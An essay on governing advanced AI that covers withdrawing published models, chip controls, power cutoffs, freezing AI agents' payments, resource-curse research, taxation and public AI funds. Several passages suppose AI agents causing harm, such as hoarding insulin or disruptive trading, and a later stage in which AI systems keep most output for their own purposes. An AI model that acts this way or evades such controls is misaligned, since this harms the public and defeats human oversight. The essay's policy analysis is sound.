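Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 17 June. Anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model, whatever officials in Washington or Beijing decide. Reddie observes that nobody can contain such a model after publication. The Biden administration's short-lived export rule for model weights exempted published ones, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* concludes that export controls work only where there is something physical to stop.

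Several companies can also host the same published model. Kilo, which sells access to many models, lists three American hosts for the Chinese model MiniMax M3 in its blog post *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*. A government could order its own companies to stop offering a published model, and the large ones would probably obey. But it would have to find every host and could not easily reach a criminal with a private server.

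Sacks described GLM-5.2 as "just a tick below Opus 4.8", the model that Fable's users fell back on. Withdrawing a leading model therefore delays access to its capabilities for roughly as long as it takes for an equally capable model to become available for download. If that takes six months, hospitals and banks have that long to repair the flaws the model can find. The delay may be well worth having for a particular danger, but it is less useful against drift, which could continue with slightly weaker agents.

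Other governments had no say in the shutdown. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that if someone else controls your infrastructure, they can unplug it. Forrester advised companies against simply moving to a European or Chinese supplier, which would exchange one government's control for another's. It recommended testing substitutes in advance. Such testing would make a future withdrawal less disruptive, and therefore easier for a government to order, but it would also help users get around the withdrawal.

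### Chips and the data centres that hold them

A downloaded model still needs physical chips to run on. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. Chinese laboratories got round this legally by renting chips in data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Because the licence applies to the chip, the Commerce Department may avoid the question that troubled lawyers in June, whether using a distant computer is an export.

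Smugglers got round the earlier controls. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's chips, partly by relabelling them as the products of an invented company. The uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled is itself a problem. The sulphur cap worked because every chimney had a monitor, but most chips don't report their location. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring them to.

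Imperfect controls can still slow a competitor. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses all its rented chips. But chips already installed will run for years, so export controls cannot stop an agent that is causing trouble now.

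Cutting the electricity would stop those chips. A Texas law of 2025 requires large new users of power, including data centres, to install equipment that lets utilities disconnect them in a grid emergency. The law is meant to protect the power supply to homes, but it shows that an authority can have a physical switch built in advance. Disconnecting a data centre to stop a trading agent may also shut down a hospital's records and a school's email. It may not stop the agent either, because many data centres have generators that take over when the grid fails, and the agent's owner could move it to another site within minutes.

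Governments more often limit growth by restricting access to electricity. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s, after they began to strain the supply. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because those with existing contracts kept expanding. In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed about $98 billion of projects between April and June 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research project. But a developer turned away by one county can try another, and residents who object to noise or higher bills are not deciding what the computers do.

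### Cutting off an agent's money

An agent that buys and sells also needs a way to pay, even if it runs on a downloaded model and smuggled chips. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton proposes governing agents through the payment system. He works in payments at the Bank of England, but the proposal is his own. Most payments pass through a few banks, card networks and messaging systems, which already watch for money laundering and block people under sanctions. Governments could require them to monitor and block agents in a similar way.

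Denton suggests that owners register the accounts and digital wallets their agents control. Authorities could then cap how much an agent spends, restrict what it buys, flag unusual activity or cut the agent off in an emergency. People would keep their present freedom over their own money. Officials could relax the limits if the fears turned out to be exaggerated.

This would be much more selective than withdrawing a model. If one company's purchasing agent started buying up a city's supply of insulin, an authority could freeze that agent's account within minutes while millions of other people kept using the same model. The authority could also try lowering the agent's spending limit first, whereas a shutdown can't be applied in steps.

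Agents might pay in cryptocurrency instead. Denton answers that most suppliers and workers still want ordinary money, so an agent has to convert its tokens somewhere, and authorities can watch the exchanges where it does. This holds for food and wages, but less well for computing power or data from a seller who accepts tokens, because the agent then has nothing to convert. If more sellers accept tokens, an agent could pay for its own operation without using an exchange, though it would still struggle to buy a warehouse.

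Registration is a harder problem. Most agent orders go through ordinary checkout pages, so the bank sees only a customer buying groceries. An owner who wants to avoid a spending cap can leave the agent unregistered. Banks could look for purchases made at inhuman speed or hours, but an agent can slow down. It might be better to reward registration, for example by refunding customers when a registered agent buys the wrong thing. Denton mentions a journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him, and the prospect of a refund would give someone like him a good reason to register.

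Even full registration would miss most management decisions, since an agent can choose which factory to close without paying for anything itself.

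## Oil states and governments that do not need their citizens' work

Even if a government can freeze an AI agent's bank account within minutes, whether it uses that power for the public's benefit depends partly on how much it needs the public. Governments now rely on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over much of this, which would give states less reason to serve the people they govern.

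They think this dependence may have protected citizens more than elections have. States that needed skilled workers built schools, and states that needed willing soldiers extended political rights. Even a dictator has to avoid giving orders his police would refuse. Obedient machines would remove that limit, and automated surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring what voters wanted.

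Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument based on *rentier states*, which get their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on their people's work. A government that sells oil has little financial reason to build schools, because educated citizens don't make the oil worth more. Drago and Laine expect governments funded by AI profits to behave similarly. They would conclude that this had happened if taxes on AI companies supplied a share of government revenue comparable to oil's share in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

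Norway has large oil revenues, yet few governments treat their citizens better. Autocracies with similar resource income also differ in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which Oman's ruler reduced by spending on public services. Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would need to do the same.

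### Whether oil prevents democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, scoring each country's democracy from 0 to 10. He allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. He estimated that oil lowered the score by 1.5 points in a country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the rentier explanation, since farming employs many people and its revenue goes mostly to private owners.

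Ross proposed three reasons for the effect. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for security forces, and it makes a country richer without the education and skilled work that usually encourage democracy. He also estimated that oil did more damage in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year lowered the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, and by 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

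Such comparisons can mislead because oil states may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate their oil. Comparing each country with itself over time can reduce this problem. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their argument on this kind of comparison, using data from 1800 to 2006. They examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources. In eight of them, more resource income went with less democracy, as the theory predicts. In 19 it went with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

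Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the effect began around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, a country with little or no oil had a 1.67% chance of becoming democratic in any given year, and an oil producer had a 1.74% chance. From 1981 to 2002, the chance rose to 3.70% for countries with little or no oil and fell to 1.56% for oil producers. At the later rates, about 56% of countries without oil would become democratic within 22 years, compared with 29% of oil producers. Many oil states became more democratic in this period, but countries without oil moved further towards democracy. Haber and Menaldo saw no curse because they compared oil states only with their own past.

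Andersen and Ross attribute the timing to a change in who received the oil money. In poorer countries, foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated contracts. They cite one estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If their explanation is right, income from AI would have little effect on a state's behaviour while companies kept it, and much more once the state depended on it.

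Their reply is convincing about the nineteenth century, when no country produced enough oil for the data to show its effects. It is less convincing about the size of the effect since 1980. A large rise in oil income lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 when they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points when they dated it to 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores among authoritarian producers.

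The effect may also be regional. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the apparent global pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. In Ross's data, controlling separately for the Arabian Peninsula reduced the estimated effect of oil by about 60% but did not eliminate it. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

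Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil helped autocracies survive but had no average effect on democracies. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), a review of hundreds of studies, also concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. On this evidence, AI income is more likely to entrench China's government than to end elections in the United States. But oil states have always needed people as soldiers and officials, and many have needed them to run the oil industry, so they offer no precedent for a government that could replace all these people with AI.

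### Corruption in Brazilian towns

A democracy can keep its elections and still serve its citizens worse. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied what happens when a town's government receives more money that doesn't come from local taxes. Brazil's federal government gives towns larger grants once their population passes certain thresholds. Towns just above a threshold should otherwise resemble those just below it, so differences between them probably come from the money. The federal government also audits towns chosen by lottery, which gave the researchers a measure of corruption.

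A 10% larger grant raised the share of towns with any recorded corruption by 4.7 percentage points and the share with severe corruption by 7.3 points. The share of the mayor's challengers who had a college degree fell by 2.7 points. Mayors' chance of re-election still rose by 4 points.

Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters see the services they receive but not what the mayor steals. If a mayor takes 500,000 reais from a budget of 10 million, services shrink by 5%, and residents may decide that he is incompetent. If the budget doubles to 20 million, the same theft reduces services by 2.5%, and they are still much better than before. He can therefore steal more without losing votes. The data fit this account, because voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above a threshold.

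This evidence is stronger than the comparisons between countries, and it applies quite well to income from AI. If AI companies paid for a tenfold increase in public spending, few voters might notice that officials had diverted a tenth of it. But Brollo and colleagues also cite work by Stephan Litschig, who found that the same Brazilian grants increased spending on schools and improved literacy in the 1980s. The towns' residents probably did benefit from the grants, though less than they should have.

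### Norway and Alaska

When an oil company made the first big discovery in Norwegian waters in 1969, Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years, and its civil service worked well and had little corruption. The government now takes 78% of oil companies' profits and puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad. In 2025 the fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Under a guideline that most parties accept, the government should spend about 3% of the fund a year, its expected return after inflation. Ordinary taxes still pay for most public spending, so the government has kept its financial interest in people's work.

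Alaska gave more of the money directly to residents. Voters created its Permanent Fund by constitutional amendment in November 1976, months before oil began to flow through the new pipeline. The amendment requires the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties and forbids it to spend the savings. Since 1982 the state has paid every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. It also abolished its personal income tax in 1980, which made it more dependent on oil.

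The dividend was easier to cut than the fund. When oil prices fell, the governor halved the 2016 dividend to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the constitution did not protect the dividend. Legislators now decide each year how to divide the earnings between dividends and public services. In 2007 the head of an oil services company admitted bribing some legislators while they were rewriting the oil tax. Federal prosecutors brought that case, much as federal auditors exposed the Brazilian mayors. A state that depends on income from AI may also need investigators its own government does not control.

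Both places had working courts and elections before the money came, which probably helped. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already highly democratic did not. A model summarised by Princeton University predicts that regions with more education and stronger communities before extraction are more likely to escape the resource curse. But in the same model, a shock can push even a diversified economy into dependence on one resource, and recovery is difficult. The effect of good institutions is also hard to separate from that of wealth, because countries usually had both or neither before they found oil.

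Most leading AI companies are in the United States, which has old institutions and a diverse economy. But oil left the rest of Norway's economy in place, including taxes on wages. If AI replaces much of people's paid work, a country could lose its other sources of income as its income from AI grows.

### Taxes when wages shrink

Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. Across the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions make up about half of all tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise from wages. People work less as the tax rate rises, so revenue peaks at some rate. As a share of the economy's output, the peak is

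*s*/(1 + *εs*),

where *s* is labour's share of output and *ε* measures how strongly hours of work respond to pay after tax. With *ε* at 0.5, the peak is 46% of output if workers earn 60% of it, as they do now, but 18% if they earn only 20%. American governments collect about 25% of output in taxes of all kinds. Output might grow so much that a smaller share of it paid for the same services, but the public would probably also need more support.

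Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments first rely more on taxing consumption. A 25% tax on purchases leaves someone with $100 able to buy goods worth $80, whether the money came from wages or an inheritance. A 20% tax on both wages and existing wealth would have the same effect. The consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend their money this year or next. It would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace every American tax.

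High consumption taxes give people more reason to buy things off the books or make them at home. Korinek and Lockwood would respond by taxing some goods more than others and, if inequality stayed high, by taxing the return on capital. They would tax robots or AI output only when households buy the service. Taxing a family's cleaning robot is much like any other sales tax, but taxing a factory's robots discourages investment that would make goods cheaper.

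Many countries could raise more money from their existing value-added taxes, but the American federal government would have to create one. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible change with the creation of the welfare state and the modern income tax, and notes that such reforms sometimes came late.

A consumption tax would do little about the incentive that worries Kulveit and colleagues. If a government pays an unemployed accountant $100 and taxes purchases at 25%, it gets $20 back when she spends the money, which still leaves it $80 worse off than if it had paid her nothing. When she lived on her own wages, the government gained from her education and her job.

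Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems keep most of the economy's output for their own purposes and people consume little of it. Taxes on human wages and consumption would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital. Taxing more now would leave less capital to grow and be taxed later. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%, or $40 billion on $1 trillion of capital. If people are less willing to wait and the capital grows by 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%. The model assumes that the government can still collect the tax from systems that control most of the economy, and that it wants to spend the money on people.

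### Profits that can leave the country

Oil companies can't move Norway's oil fields abroad to avoid its 78% tax. The tax also does little to discourage drilling, because companies can deduct what they invest. Korinek and Lockwood favour heavy taxes on *rents*, which are profits beyond what is needed to attract investment. A dominant AI company might earn large rents, but it can shift them to a low-tax country by assigning its software to a subsidiary there and having the rest of the group pay to use it.

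The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies moved 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015, or more than $600 billion. To identify these profits, they compared profits with wages. Local companies typically earned 30–40 cents of profit for each dollar of wages, while foreign-owned companies in Ireland earned about $8, and the economists treated most such differences as profits moved from elsewhere. This method would work badly for a company run by AI agents, which might earn $8 of profit per dollar of wages without moving any profits. Tax inspectors who use wages as a sign of real activity would have the same difficulty.

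In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for companies with yearly revenue above €750 million. If a subsidiary in a tax haven pays 5%, the parent company's home country can collect the other 10%. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. A company that moves $1 billion of profit from a country with a 25% tax to one with a 5% tax would save $200 million without the minimum and $100 million with it.

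The rules also exempt profit equal to a percentage of a company's payroll and of the value of its buildings and equipment. When that percentage reaches its long-run level of 5%, a data centre worth $10 billion will exempt $500 million of profit a year from the minimum tax. Countries can therefore still use low taxes to compete for data centres, even ones where nobody works.

In January 2026 the countries behind the agreement exempted groups with American parent companies from both kinds of collection by other governments. The United States had argued that its own minimum taxes were enough. Its effective tax rate on foreign profits is roughly 13–14%, and a company can average low-tax profits in one country with high-tax profits in another. Tax havens may still charge American subsidiaries the 15%, and many now do, but they keep the money. The exemption covers most of the leading AI companies,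 so the United States will largely decide how much tax they pay on profits they move abroad.

A fast-growing company may report little profit anywhere. Korinek and Lockwood note that when firms can deduct interest and also write off equipment faster than it loses value, the tax system can subsidise investments made with borrowed money. Technology companies now borrow heavily to build data centres. A government that waits for corporate taxes to replace taxes on wages could therefore face several years of low revenue. Consumption taxes have an advantage here because governments collect them where the customer lives.

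### Owning part of the companies

A government could also own shares in AI companies through a public fund. A fund that holds 20% of a company has a claim on 20% of its profits, wherever the company reports them. Korinek and Lockwood see such funds as insurance, because the shares should gain value if AI replaces most workers and revenue from taxes on wages collapses. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but wages and the taxes on them hold up. This works best if the government buys early, before investors who expect large profits bid up the price.

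They also discuss two private versions. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to share exceptionally large profits. Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares directly. Direct ownership makes people less dependent on a legislature's yearly decisions, but those who sell their shares early would lose this protection.

Public ownership does not remove the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and may add to it. A government that depends on dividends from AI companies loses money when it withdraws a harmful model or caps what agents may do. Norway's fund largely avoids this conflict because it invests only abroad and spreads its money over thousands of companies. A country that put most of its savings into its own AI companies would have much more to lose from regulating them.

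### What voters achieved in 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November election.

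Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found little sign that AI had swung votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so it probably did not decide the election. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favoured stricter safety rules did well. Money from AI companies was therefore not enough to win, at least in a year when many voters had other reasons to turn against the president's party. Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

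Investors also took the vote seriously. AI-related shares fell sharply on 5 November, and one reason Reuters gave was that the Democrats might slow the construction of data centres. Investors were also worried about financing and returns, so the fall doesn't measure how much influence they thought voters had. If Congress passed a law over the industry's objections in 2027, that would be better evidence of voters' influence.

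These voters still earned most of the country's wages and paid most of its taxes, so the election can't show what a government would do if it needed neither their work nor their money. It does suggest that Americans can still demand a public fund, a new tax or independent auditors before their government stops needing them. Alaskans voted to protect their fund before most of the oil money arrived, but their amendment did not protect the yearly dividend, so the governor was able to halve it in 2016.
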